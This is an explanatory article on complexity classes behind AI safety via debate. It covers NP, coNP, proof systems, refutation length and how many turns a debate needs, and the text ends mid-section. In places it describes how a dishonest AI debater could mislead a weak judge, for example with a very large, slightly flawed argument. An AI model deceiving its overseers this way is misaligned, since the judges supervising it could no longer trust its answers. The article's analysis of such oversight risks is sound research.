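# Complexity classes for debate protocols and the verification of refutations

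## Yes-or-no questions, a limited judge and two debaters

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to the same question, and a much less capable judge decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies questions by the time, memory or outside help needed to answer them, provides tools for studying which questions such a judge can settle. Complexity theorists had studied debates long before anyone connected them with AI safety. *Probabilistic Debate Systems* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) opens with two candidates and a voter who has time to catch only a few bits of what they say.

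Suppose a company wants to know whether a program of two million lines contains a bug that leaks customers' passwords. One AI system, Alice, argues that it does, and another, Bob, argues that it does not. The engineer who must judge between them cannot read the whole program, and both systems understand the code far better. Alice can point to one line and describe an input that makes it print a password, which the engineer can test in minutes. Bob has no such line because his answer concerns everything the program could do.

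### Questions, certificates and polynomial time

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever leak a password, so a usable version of the question needs a time limit: does some $n$-bit input make an $n$-bit program leak a password within $n^2$ steps? Complexity theorists represent a yes-or-no question like this as a *language*, the set $L$ of all inputs, written as strings of 0s and 1s, for which the correct answer is "yes". Here each input $x$ is a program, with $x \in L$ if it leaks a password within the limit and $x \notin L$ if it does not. A method decides $L$ only if it is right about every $x$.

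A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps on an input of length $n$ stays below some fixed polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $5n^3$. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^2$ by four. Testing a program on every $n$-bit input takes $2^n$ runs, and doubling $n$ squares that number. An input of 300 bits is fewer than forty characters of text, but there are more such inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

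Running the program on one given input for $n^2$ steps is a polynomial-time job. Write $R(x,w)=1$ if program $x$ leaks when it runs on input $w$, and $R(x,w)=0$ if it does not. Then

$$x \in L \iff \exists w\; R(x,w)=1, \qquad\qquad x \notin L \iff \forall w\; R(x,w)=0.$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there exists" and $\forall$ means "for all". A *certificate* (or *witness*) for the answer "yes" is a short string $w$ with $R(x,w)=1$, which lets someone confirm the answer in polynomial time. The answer "no" amounts to $2^n$ separate facts, one for each input, but some safe programs have a short proof of safety, for instance because they never open the password file. The problem of NP versus coNP is whether every "no" to a question of this kind has a short proof.

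### The protocol of 2018

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five parts:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debates serve as training. Afterwards, a user can ask for an answer and stop at the second step. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither is forced to defend a falsehood. The mathematical versions usually assign one debater to argue "yes" and the other "no", and the rest of this section does the same with Alice and Bob.

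The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can find no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had replied to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because she had committed to Alaska and Bali was a good enough reply to that. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is informative about the rest of the tree only because a strong opponent would have exploited any bad move.

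"AI safety via debate" depends on a claim it calls central, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treats the truth of that claim in any given setting as an empirical matter. Because little can be proved about what a human judge will accept, the paper gets its theorems by replacing the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm $H$, which takes in the question and the debate and returns one bit. "Arbitrary" means that the designer may pick a different $H$ for each language, much as one would write different instructions for judges of different subjects. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Since only the judge is weak, the model isolates how far weak supervision can reach when the debaters' ability is no obstacle.

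A polynomial-time judge is only a loose model of a real person, and Irving and colleagues call the resulting arguments "analogies only". Such a judge could read all two million lines of the program, which the engineer cannot. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which sorts several oversight schemes by the questions they can answer, assumes that a human can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. A commenter objected that people can solve small cases of problems thought to require more than polynomial time, yet cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, which requires only polynomial time. The objection seems right, because polynomial time describes how effort grows with the size of the question, whereas a person has a fixed amount of effort to spend.

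Later work models the human in a second way, as an *oracle*, a black box that answers queries but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ that receives a string and returns 0 or 1 in a single step. This suits questions that partly depend on human judgement. In an example from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a literature review has to exclude every study with "clear" methodological flaws, and no formula settles what counts as clear. The debaters may also query the oracle, which represents predicting what a person would say, but only the judge's queries use human time.

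### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol decides a language if the defender of the correct answer can win, whichever answer that is. The 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues splits this into two conditions, with numbers $c$ and $s$ such that $c > \tfrac12 > s$:

- *Completeness.* If $x \in L$, an honest Alice wins with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness.* If $x \notin L$, an honest Bob holds Alice's probability of winning to at most $s$, whatever Alice does.

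When the protocol is deterministic, $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, so the honest side always wins. When it is randomized, the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority result. An honest debater who wins each debate with probability $2/3$ wins the majority of three independent debates with probability $20/27$, about 74 per cent, and more repetitions bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Soundness in a debate requires only that Bob always have an answer, so the judge may be quite easy to fool when Bob is absent. In a proof system with a single prover, soundness means that nothing the prover writes will fool the judge.

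Quantifiers express the same idea. Suppose Alice makes one statement $a$, Bob replies with $b$, and a judge $V$ without randomness outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when $\exists a\, \forall b\; V(x,a,b)=1$, meaning she has a statement that wins against every reply. The negation is $\forall a\, \exists b\; V(x,a,b)=0$, meaning Bob has a winning reply to every statement. One of the two must hold. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the same argument applies to any number of turns and any judge without randomness, so one side always has a winning strategy.

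The side with a winning strategy is not necessarily the side that is right. For example, if the judge always rules for Alice, she has a winning strategy on every program, so the protocol has perfect completeness but no soundness. Designing a protocol means choosing rules that give the winning strategy to the side that is right.

A very short protocol is enough for the leak question. Alice names an input $w$, the judge runs the program on it, and Alice wins if a password comes out. Otherwise Bob wins without having to say anything. The protocol is complete because Alice can name a leaking input if the program leaks, and it is sound because every input she names will fail if the program doesn't leak. Bob wins by the *default ruling*, the judge's rule for who wins when a debater fails to produce the required exhibit.

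### Two things that "refutation" can mean

Suppose Alice says that a customer name longer than 255 characters makes line 41,200 print a password to a public log. Bob replies that an earlier line cuts every name to 100 characters. If he is right, he has refuted Alice's *argument*, but the program may still leak somewhere else, such as in line 900,000. To refute the *claim* that the program leaks, he would have to show that no input causes a leak.

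The same gap exists on the other side. Suppose Bob offers a proof of safety that goes through the program module by module, and Alice finds a mistake in the part about the seventh module. She has refuted his argument, but the program may still be safe. If she instead produces an input that makes the program leak, she has refuted his claim. Some step of his proof must then be wrong, but she may not know which one. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe debates in which both sides know that a conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step in the long argument for it.

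Debate relies heavily on the weaker kind of refutation. Under the 2018 rules, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. In ordinary reasoning, it would be a fallacy to infer that the opponent's conclusion is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The inference is valid under *optimal play*, the assumption that each debater finds and uses a winning strategy whenever one exists. If there had been a real leak, Alice would have named it, so the fact that she named a harmless line implies that there was none. Without optimal play, the engineer learns very little from Bob's victory beyond the fact that line 41,200 is harmless.

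In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that a mathematical proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one logical inference, simple enough for a judge to check without knowing what most of the words mean. If the inference holds, Alice loses. She cannot switch to another lemma because she committed to where the *first* error was. The judge then accepts the whole proof after checking one inference, and the only reason to trust the rest is that Alice was looking for the most damaging accusation she could make and chose this one.

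Default rulings matter for the same reason, because they determine which debater's failure counts as evidence. In the short leak protocol the default favours Bob, so Alice's failure to exhibit a leak counts as evidence of safety. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a rule under which an argument stands if the other side cannot exhibit a flaw in it. They found that a dishonest debater could exploit this rule with a very large and slightly flawed argument.

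### Checked by the judge, or correct only if the debaters play well

"The judge can settle this question" can mean several things, and the short leak protocol illustrates the differences. In one sense, it means that the judge can check the answer alone once someone has supplied the evidence. If Alice names an input and a password comes out, the engineer has seen the leak, regardless of whether Alice is honest or clever, or whether Bob is present. According to Irving and colleagues, this kind of direct judging can settle only questions in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a certificate.

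When the same protocol rules "no", the engineer has only seen one input out of $2^n$ fail to cause a leak. The ruling is correct if Alice plays optimally, but nothing the engineer has seen confirms that she did. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* counts a scheme as answering a question if its answer is always correct at the optimum, which does not mean that a polynomial-time human could verify that answer. Similarly, a novice can count the score at the end of a game of Go and say who won. But whether the winner's opening position was a theoretical win depends on all possible games, and the score of one game settles it only if both players were perfect. Theorems about the large classes that debate can reach, up to PSPACE (the questions solvable with polynomial memory), are likewise about the outcome of optimal play.

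Real debaters may fail to find a winning move that exists. If the program has a leak that Alice cannot find, the engineer wrongly rules that the program is safe, although nobody lied. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, see the same difficulty for Bob in the 2018 theorem, where Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and Bob must work out which of them is false. That may take far more computation than writing the sub-claims did. The 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues addresses the problem by limiting the honest debaters' computation time while still requiring them to beat opponents with unlimited time, a requirement that fewer questions meet.

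Training may also fail to produce even the best play a debater is capable of. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), concedes that there is no guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt the assumptions that the two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, and look for protocols that need only one prover. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of any theory of such oversight. Barnes and Christiano concluded from their experiments that when the honest debater has limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that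 the debater has the resources to verify.

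## Proving a claim and refuting it: NP, coNP and the questions in both

In the short leak protocol, the judge can check a "yes", but the reliability of a "no" depends on how well Alice plays. A short proof of safety would remove that dependence, but nobody knows whether every safe program has one. To state this problem exactly, we need to define NP and coNP.

### Two classes that mirror each other

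A language $L$ belongs to *NP* if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time check $R$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$x \in L \iff \exists w,\ |w| \le p(|x|):\; R(x,w)=1.$$

It belongs to *coNP* if there are a $p$ and an $R$ such that

$$x \in L \iff \forall w,\ |w| \le p(|x|):\; R(x,w)=1.$$

Here $|w|$ is the length of $w$. In NP, a string that passes the check is a certificate for "yes". In coNP, a string that fails the check is a counterexample, and so a certificate for "no".

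Swapping the yes and no answers turns the definition of NP into that of coNP, and vice versa. Suppose $L$ is in NP with check $R$, and let $\bar L$ be the language of all inputs outside $L$. An input $x$ is in $\bar L$ exactly when every $w$ fails the check, so $1-R(x,w)=1$ for all $w$. Since $1-R$ is as easy to compute as $R$, $\bar L$ is in coNP. The same argument shows that the complement of any coNP language is in NP. "Does this program leak a password?" is therefore in NP and "Is this program safe?" is in coNP, even though an answer to either question settles the other.

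NP and coNP overlap, so coNP is not the complement of NP, despite its name. P lies inside the overlap, because a judge who can work out the answer alone can ignore the certificate. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because swapping an algorithm's yes and no answers does not slow it down. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP. Every "no" answer to an NP question might have a short proof, even if no fast method can always find it.

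*Satisfiability* (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula is usually a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of several variables or negated variables to be true. SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and that every language $L$ in NP has a polynomial-time translation $f$ such that $x \in L$ exactly when $f(x)$ is satisfiable. For the leak question, $f$ encodes each step of the program's run as clauses.

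If every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate of unsatisfiability, then whenever $x \notin L$, the certificate for $f(x)$ would also certify that $x \notin L$. Every "no" answer to a question in NP would therefore have a short certificate, and NP and coNP would be equal. The same argument applies to any other NP-complete question.

### Proof systems and the Cook–Reckhow theorem

No assignment of truth values to $a$ and $b$ satisfies all four of the clauses $(a \vee b)$, $(\bar a \vee b)$, $(a \vee \bar b)$ and $(\bar a \vee \bar b)$, where $\vee$ means "or" and a bar means "not". One way to show this is to try all four assignments. Another is to derive a contradiction. The first two clauses imply that $b$ is true, whatever $a$ is, and the last two imply that $b$ is false. These steps use a rule called *resolution*, which combines a clause that contains a variable with a clause that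 contains its negation and drops the variable. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try, but a derivation may need far fewer lines.

Researchers in proof complexity call such a derivation a *refutation*, in the sense that it rules out every satisfying assignment. Their definition of a proof system, introduced by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow in the 1970s, covers far more than resolution. As *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) states it, a proof system is a polynomial-time function $S$ from strings to tautologies (formulas true under every assignment) whose outputs include every tautology. If $S(\pi)=\varphi$, then $\pi$ is a proof of $\varphi$. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so a proof system is also a system for refuting formulas. It is *polynomially bounded* if, for some constant $c$, every tautology $\varphi$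 has a proof of length at most $|\varphi|^c$.

By the Cook–Reckhow theorem, a polynomially bounded proof system exists if and only if NP = coNP. Both directions of the proof are short.

Suppose that the proof system $S$ is polynomially bounded. Then each tautology $\varphi$ has a short proof $\pi$, and a judge can check in polynomial time that $S(\pi)=\varphi$. The set of tautologies is therefore in NP. Every language in coNP reduces to this set in polynomial time, so coNP is contained in NP. Taking complements shows that NP is also contained in coNP.

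Conversely, suppose NP = coNP. The set of tautologies is in coNP and hence in NP, so it has a polynomial-time check $R(\varphi,w)$ with short certificates. Define $S(\varphi,w)=\varphi$ if $R(\varphi,w)=1$, and let $S$ return some fixed tautology on every other string. Then $S$ is a proof system in which each tautology $\varphi$ has a short proof $(\varphi,w)$, where $w$ is a short certificate for $\varphi$.

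Proving NP ≠ coNP requires showing that *every* proof system, including those not yet invented, needs very long proofs for some tautologies. According to *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026), nobody has established this. Researchers can prove such lower bounds for weak systems. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute the obviously false claim that $n+1$ pigeons can sit in $n$ holes with no two sharing a hole. Cook had already found polynomial-length refutations in a stronger system, *extended resolution*, which lets a proof define new variables as abbreviations. The length of a refutation therefore depends heavily on the kinds of reasoning permitted. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) describes progress from weak systems to stronger ones as slow.

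The same point comes up in a dispute over a claimed solution. Gordeev and a co-author have sketched proofs that NP = coNP = PSPACE, and Emil Jeřábek answered with exponential lower bounds on proofs in the logic they used. In *A note on Jeřábek's paper 'A simplified lower bound for implicational logic'* (2026), Gordeev and E. H. reply that those bounds concern a different proof system from theirs. A lower bound for one system doesn't carry over to the others, so the reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that their own short proofs exist. Other 2026 papers on proof complexity still treat the question as open.

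### Why most theorists expect the classes to differ

If NP = coNP, every safe program would have a short proof that it is safe within its time limit, and every map that cannot be coloured with three colours would have a short proof that it cannot. A single method of proof would have to give short proofs in all these cases, however irregular the program or the map. Decades of work on refuting formulas have not produced such a method.

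An analogy also suggests that NP and coNP differ. Suppose Bob could run the program but not read it. Any list of fewer than $2^n$ test results would leave some input untested, and the program might leak on that input, so no short certificate of safety could exist. NP and coNP therefore provably differ in this black-box setting. But people can analyse the text of a real program, and the analogy doesn't rule out that a clever analysis could always give a short certificate.

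In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, William Gasarch gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability without success, and such an algorithm would solve everything in NP. Gasarch wrote this about two years before publishing it on 1 November 2026. By the time he published it, AI systems had refuted three other conjectures that also rested largely on many failed attempts. One was that finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that sum to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$.

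These three refutations weaken the argument from failure, but less than their number suggests. They concerned exact exponents, whereas P versus NP and NP versus coNP concern the much coarser distinction between polynomial and superpolynomial bounds. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP only slightly, from 97 to 95 per cent, after one of the refutations, and raising it to 96 per cent when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Confidence in NP ≠ coNP should be no higher than confidence in P ≠ NP, because NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP.

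P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow described it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) as the biggest open problem in mathematics. NP ≠ coNP was therefore unproved as well. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP "by man or machine", arguing that it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm. A commenter replied that someone centuries ago could have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, which mathematicians have since proved even though it covers every possible way of packing spheres. The reply is fair, because a claim about infinitely many cases can have a finite proof, and we can infer little about the proof's length from the number of cases. Aaronson disagrees with Fortnow about the timing, and Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) quotes his feeling,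 after the recent run of AI proofs, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

### A yes of 978 bytes and a no of 200 terabytes

Three positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, form a Pythagorean triple. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

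The two halves of this theorem need very different evidence. A colouring of 1 to 7,824 is a list of 7,824 bits, or 978 bytes. A computer can check it in about a second by confirming that each of the 9,465 triples in that range contains both colours. Extending the range to 7,825 adds only seven triples, but every colouring then fails, and proving this means ruling out all $2^{7825}$ of them.

To prove the impossibility, Heule and colleagues turned it into a formula. The variable $x_i$ is true if the number $i$ is red, and each triple contributes two clauses,

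$$(x_a \vee x_b \vee x_c) \quad\text{and}\quad (\bar x_a \vee \bar x_b \vee \bar x_c),$$

which say that at least one member is red and at least one is blue. They then removed triples containing a number that occurs in no other triple, since one can always choose that number's colour last. Repeating this left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. Because red and blue are interchangeable, they could also fix the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples.

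A program split the remaining problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of some further numbers. A second program, a *SAT solver*, worked on each case. It tries values until it reaches a contradiction, derives a new clause that records the reason, and continues until the clauses themselves are contradictory. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The record of the derived clauses is the proof, and a simple program can check every line. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes, roughly 200 billion times as much as the colouring.

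The length of even this single proof depends on its format and on how much computation the checker repeats. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can regenerate the full proof with more computation. A checker that repeated the entire search would need no certificate. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second verification, with a checker that was itself formally proved correct. The regenerated proof took up 175 terabytes in one format and 389 terabytes in a more detailed one. Producing the proof took 508 days of processor time, converting it took 871, and checking this "no" answer took 2,608, about five times as long as producing the proof.

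The example illustrates the asymmetry between the two answers, but it does not prove that NP and coNP differ. The 200 terabytes are the length of one proof that one program found. A much shorter proof may exist, and perhaps a mathematician will one day explain in ten pages why 7,825 is impossible. The format that Heule and colleagues used is as powerful as extended resolution, up to polynomial differences in length, so it can express, for example, the short counting argument about pigeons. A solver records whatever contradictions it runs into, and Heule and colleagues describe the result as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

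Even if the shortest proof were 200 terabytes long, that would not settle the matter either, because the classes concern how proof length grows over infinitely many inputs, and a single input has no growth rate. If the input is just the number $n$, the colouring question is now trivial. No valid colouring exists for 7,825, so none exists for any larger range, and the answer is "yes" exactly when $n \le 7{,}824$.

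### Questions with short certificates both ways

A question belongs to NP ∩ coNP if there is always a short certificate for the correct answer, whether that answer is yes or no. In a debate on such a question, whichever debater is right can give the judge a certificate that the judge can check without assuming anything about the other debater's skill. Three questions about numbers show how a short certificate can prove a "for all" statement.

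#### Prime numbers

To show that a number $n$ is *not* prime, it suffices to name a factor. Showing that it is prime appears to require ruling out every possible factor, and a 300-digit number has far too many candidates. Vaughan Pratt found a short certificate in 1975. It uses the fact that $n$ is prime exactly when some number $g$ satisfies

$$g^{\,n-1} \equiv 1 \pmod n \quad\text{and}\quad g^{(n-1)/q} \not\equiv 1 \pmod n \ \text{ for every prime } q \text{ dividing } n-1.$$

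The notation $\equiv \pmod n$ means that both sides leave the same remainder on division by $n$. For $n=31$ and $g=3$, the primes dividing $n-1=30$ are 2, 3 and 5. The judge calculates that $3^{30}$ leaves remainder 1, while $3^{15}$, $3^{10}$ and $3^{6}$ leave 30, 25 and 16. The powers of 3 therefore first return to 1 after 30 steps, so they run through 30 different nonzero remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 30. Each of these numbers has a power that leaves remainder 1, so none shares a factor greater than 1 with 31, and 31 is prime.

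The certificate must also convince the judge that 2, 3 and 5 are prime, so it includes a smaller certificate for each, and so on down to 2. The total number of primes involved grows at most in proportion to the number of digits of $n$, which keeps the whole certificate short. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for primality, so a judge no longer needs a certificate of either kind.

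#### Linear programming

Suppose a bakery earns 3 euros per loaf and 2 per cake. It can bake at most four items in total and at most three loaves, and it may bake fractions of an item. Can it earn 11 euros? Three loaves and one cake show that it can. Can it earn 12? There are infinitely many plans, but one line rules them all out. With $x$ loaves and $y$ cakes, twice the limit $x+y \le 4$ plus the limit $x \le 3$ gives

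$$3x+2y \le 2\cdot 4 + 3 = 11.$$

The goal of a linear program is to maximize $c\cdot x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$. To show that the value cannot reach a target $k$, it is enough to give multipliers $y \ge 0$ with $A^{\top}y \ge c$ and $b\cdot y < k$. Every permitted plan $x$ then satisfies $c\cdot x \le y\cdot Ax \le b\cdot y < k$. The duality theorem guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the program has permitted plans and none of them reaches the target. If no plan is permitted, a similar combination of the constraints produces a contradiction. The multipliers are never much longer to write down than the program.

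Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programming is also in P. The exact match between plans and multipliers fails if the bakery may only bake whole items. The yes-or-no question for whole numbers is NP-complete in general, so by the earlier argument, short certificates for its "no" answers would make NP equal to coNP.

#### Factoring

The answer to a factoring problem is a number, but these classes contain yes-or-no questions, so we rephrase the problem as one: given $N$ and $k$, does $N$ have a factor $d$ with $1<d\le k$? The certificate for "yes" is $d$. The certificate for "no" is the complete list of prime factors of $N$, each with its Pratt certificate. The judge checks that the factors are prime, that their product is $N$ and that the smallest exceeds $k$. For $N=8{,}633=89\times 97$, the same list shows that the answer is "no" for $k=50$ and "yes" for $k=90$. Nobody can offer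 a different valid list, because every number has only one prime factorisation.

Checking this certificate is easy, but finding it appears to be hard. A method that quickly answered the yes-or-no question could also find factors, by trying $k$ at the midpoint of a range, halving the range and repeating. For the 617-digit numbers that protect much internet traffic, about a thousand such questions would reveal the smallest factor. The widely used RSA encryption system depends on there being no such method. Basu and Sabin reported that, as of late November 2026, AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. In *Every call* (2026), Aaronson expected the AI companies to release a major theoretical advance in code-breaking soon, though not one that immediately endangered systems in use. He had also heard rumours of more. The assumption that factoring is hard might therefore be wrong. Factoring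 is also unlikely to be NP-complete, because NP and coNP would then be equal.

Pratt certificates have the same problem. To write one for $n$, a debater has to factor $n-1$. An honest debater with limited computing power may therefore find it easy to determine that $n$ is prime with the 2002 algorithm, but infeasible to prove it to a judge who accepts only Pratt certificates.

### How long a refutation has to be

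NP = coNP would require refutations of polynomial length. If there are none, the next question is how much longer they must be. Checking all $2^n$ assignments refutes any unsatisfiable formula with $n$ variables. In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues conjectured that, in the worst case, hardly anything better exists. Their *nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis* (NSETH), as *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) states it, says that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a clause width $k$ such that

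$$k\text{-TAUT} \notin \mathrm{NTIME}\big(2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}\big).$$

Here $k$-TAUT is the set of tautologies whose negations are lists of clauses with at most $k$ entries each. The statement means that, when $k$ is large enough, no proof system lets a judge without randomness confirm every "no" in, say, $2^{0.99n}$ steps. A proof of "yes" would still need only $n$ bits.

NSETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the older conjecture that solving satisfiability with three entries per clause takes $2^{cn}$ steps for some $c>0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) covers clauses of width three. OpenAI's algorithm covers every fixed width and, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), decides a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time

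$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for large $n$ the time falls below $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ for every $\varepsilon<1$. An algorithm that decides whether a formula is satisfiable also decides whether it is unsatisfiable, so a judge with that much time can confirm every "no" without a proof, which contradicts NSETH. *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022) cites a theorem of Carmosino and colleagues that, if NSETH is false, certain problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle have no linear-size circuits with a particular restricted wiring. That conclusion has been known to hold unconditionally since October 2026.

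None of this makes a "no" answer faster to check in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat today's clause-learning solvers, the kind that Heule and colleagues ran.

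#### What a randomised judge can save

Ryan Williams's *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (2016) shortens proofs of unsatisfiability by letting the judge toss coins and err with tiny probability, as in the class MA. Such a proof has length about $2^{n/2}$ and can be checked in about that many steps. NSETH concerns judges without randomness, so this result does not refute it.

The method begins by turning the formula into a polynomial $P$ that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others. A variable $x$ stays $x$, its negation becomes $1-x$, a clause becomes 1 minus the product of (1 minus each entry), and the formula becomes the product of its clauses. All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than $2^n$. Let $M=2^{n/2}$ and number the possible settings of the first half of the variables from 0 to $M-1$. For each variable in that half there is a polynomial $A_i(t)$ of degree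 below $M$ that equals the variable's value in setting $t$. Now define

$$Q(t)=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^{n/2}} P\big(A_1(t),\dots,A_{n/2}(t),\,b\big).$$

For $t$ from 0 to $M-1$, $Q(t)$ counts the satisfying assignments that begin with setting number $t$. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when every count is zero.

The prover writes down the coefficients of $Q$. If $P$ has degree $d$, there are at most about $dM$ of them. The judge picks a random number $r$ from more than $2^n$ possible values, calculates $Q(r)$ from the definition with about $M$ evaluations of $P$, and compares it with the value of the prover's polynomial at $r$. Two different polynomials of degree at most $dM$ agree on at most $dM$ points, so a false polynomial passes with probability below about $d/2^{n/2}$. If the values match, the judge evaluates the prover's polynomial at the $M$ settings and checks whether every count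 is zero.

For a formula with 100 variables, exhaustive search takes about $10^{30}$ evaluations, while this judge needs on the order of $10^{15}$, plus some overhead. By contrast, the certificate for "yes" is only 100 bits. The method also works for clauses of any width, whereas OpenAI's time bound is for fixed widths.

These figures describe the worst case over all formulas. The Pythagorean formula has 3,745 variables after simplification, so Williams's proof would have more than $2^{1800}$ coefficients. The solver's proof has between $2^{50}$ and $2^{51}$ bits, because the solver could exploit the formula's structure.

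The October algorithms still allow for long refutations. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. That hypothesis concerns algorithms, so short refutations could exist even if it is true. The necessary length of a refutation could lie anywhere from polynomial to just below exponential.

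For the leak question, the new algorithm does not help even in theory. The formula for a run of $n^2$ steps has at least about $n^2$ variables, so an algorithm that takes slightly fewer than $2^{n^2}$ steps is far slower than running the program on all $2^n$ inputs. Fortnow makes the same point about other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, whose translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Williams's method does not cover arbitrary programs either, because the polynomial for a long computation can have an enormous degree. Unless Bob can find something in this program that makes it easy to analyse, the best known general way to prove it safe is to test every input.

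## How the number of turns sets what debate can decide: from NP to PSPACE

Bob may have no short proof that the program is safe, but he can still win a debate about it, as he does by default in the short leak protocol, which has only one statement. With more turns, the same polynomial-time judge can decide questions that appear to be harder. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

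### One statement and the default ruling

The short leak protocol works for any question in NP: the judge rules "yes" if Alice shows a valid certificate, and otherwise "no" by default. Behind the default ruling is an argument:

1. If a certificate existed, Alice would have found one.
2. If she had found one, she would have shown it.
3. She has not shown one.
4. Therefore no certificate exists.

The judge observes only that Alice has not shown a certificate. Since showing one would have won her the game, the judge has reason to think she would have done so if she had one. But the judge must also assume that she is able to find a certificate if one exists.

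A protocol designer cannot simply reverse the default. Suppose the judge rules "yes" unless Bob proves that no certificate exists. If the program is safe but has no short proof of safety, Bob loses even though he is right. The default has to go against the debater who would have a short proof if they were right, so it goes against Alice for a question in NP and against Bob for a question in coNP.

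Questions in NP ∩ coNP, such as the factoring question, need no default. The judge asks both debaters for a certificate and rules for whoever produces a valid one. They cannot both succeed, and if neither does, the judge can decline to rule. An incompetent debater can therefore leave the judge without an answer, whereas in the NP protocol an incompetent Alice can cause a wrong "no".

### A plan and a flaw

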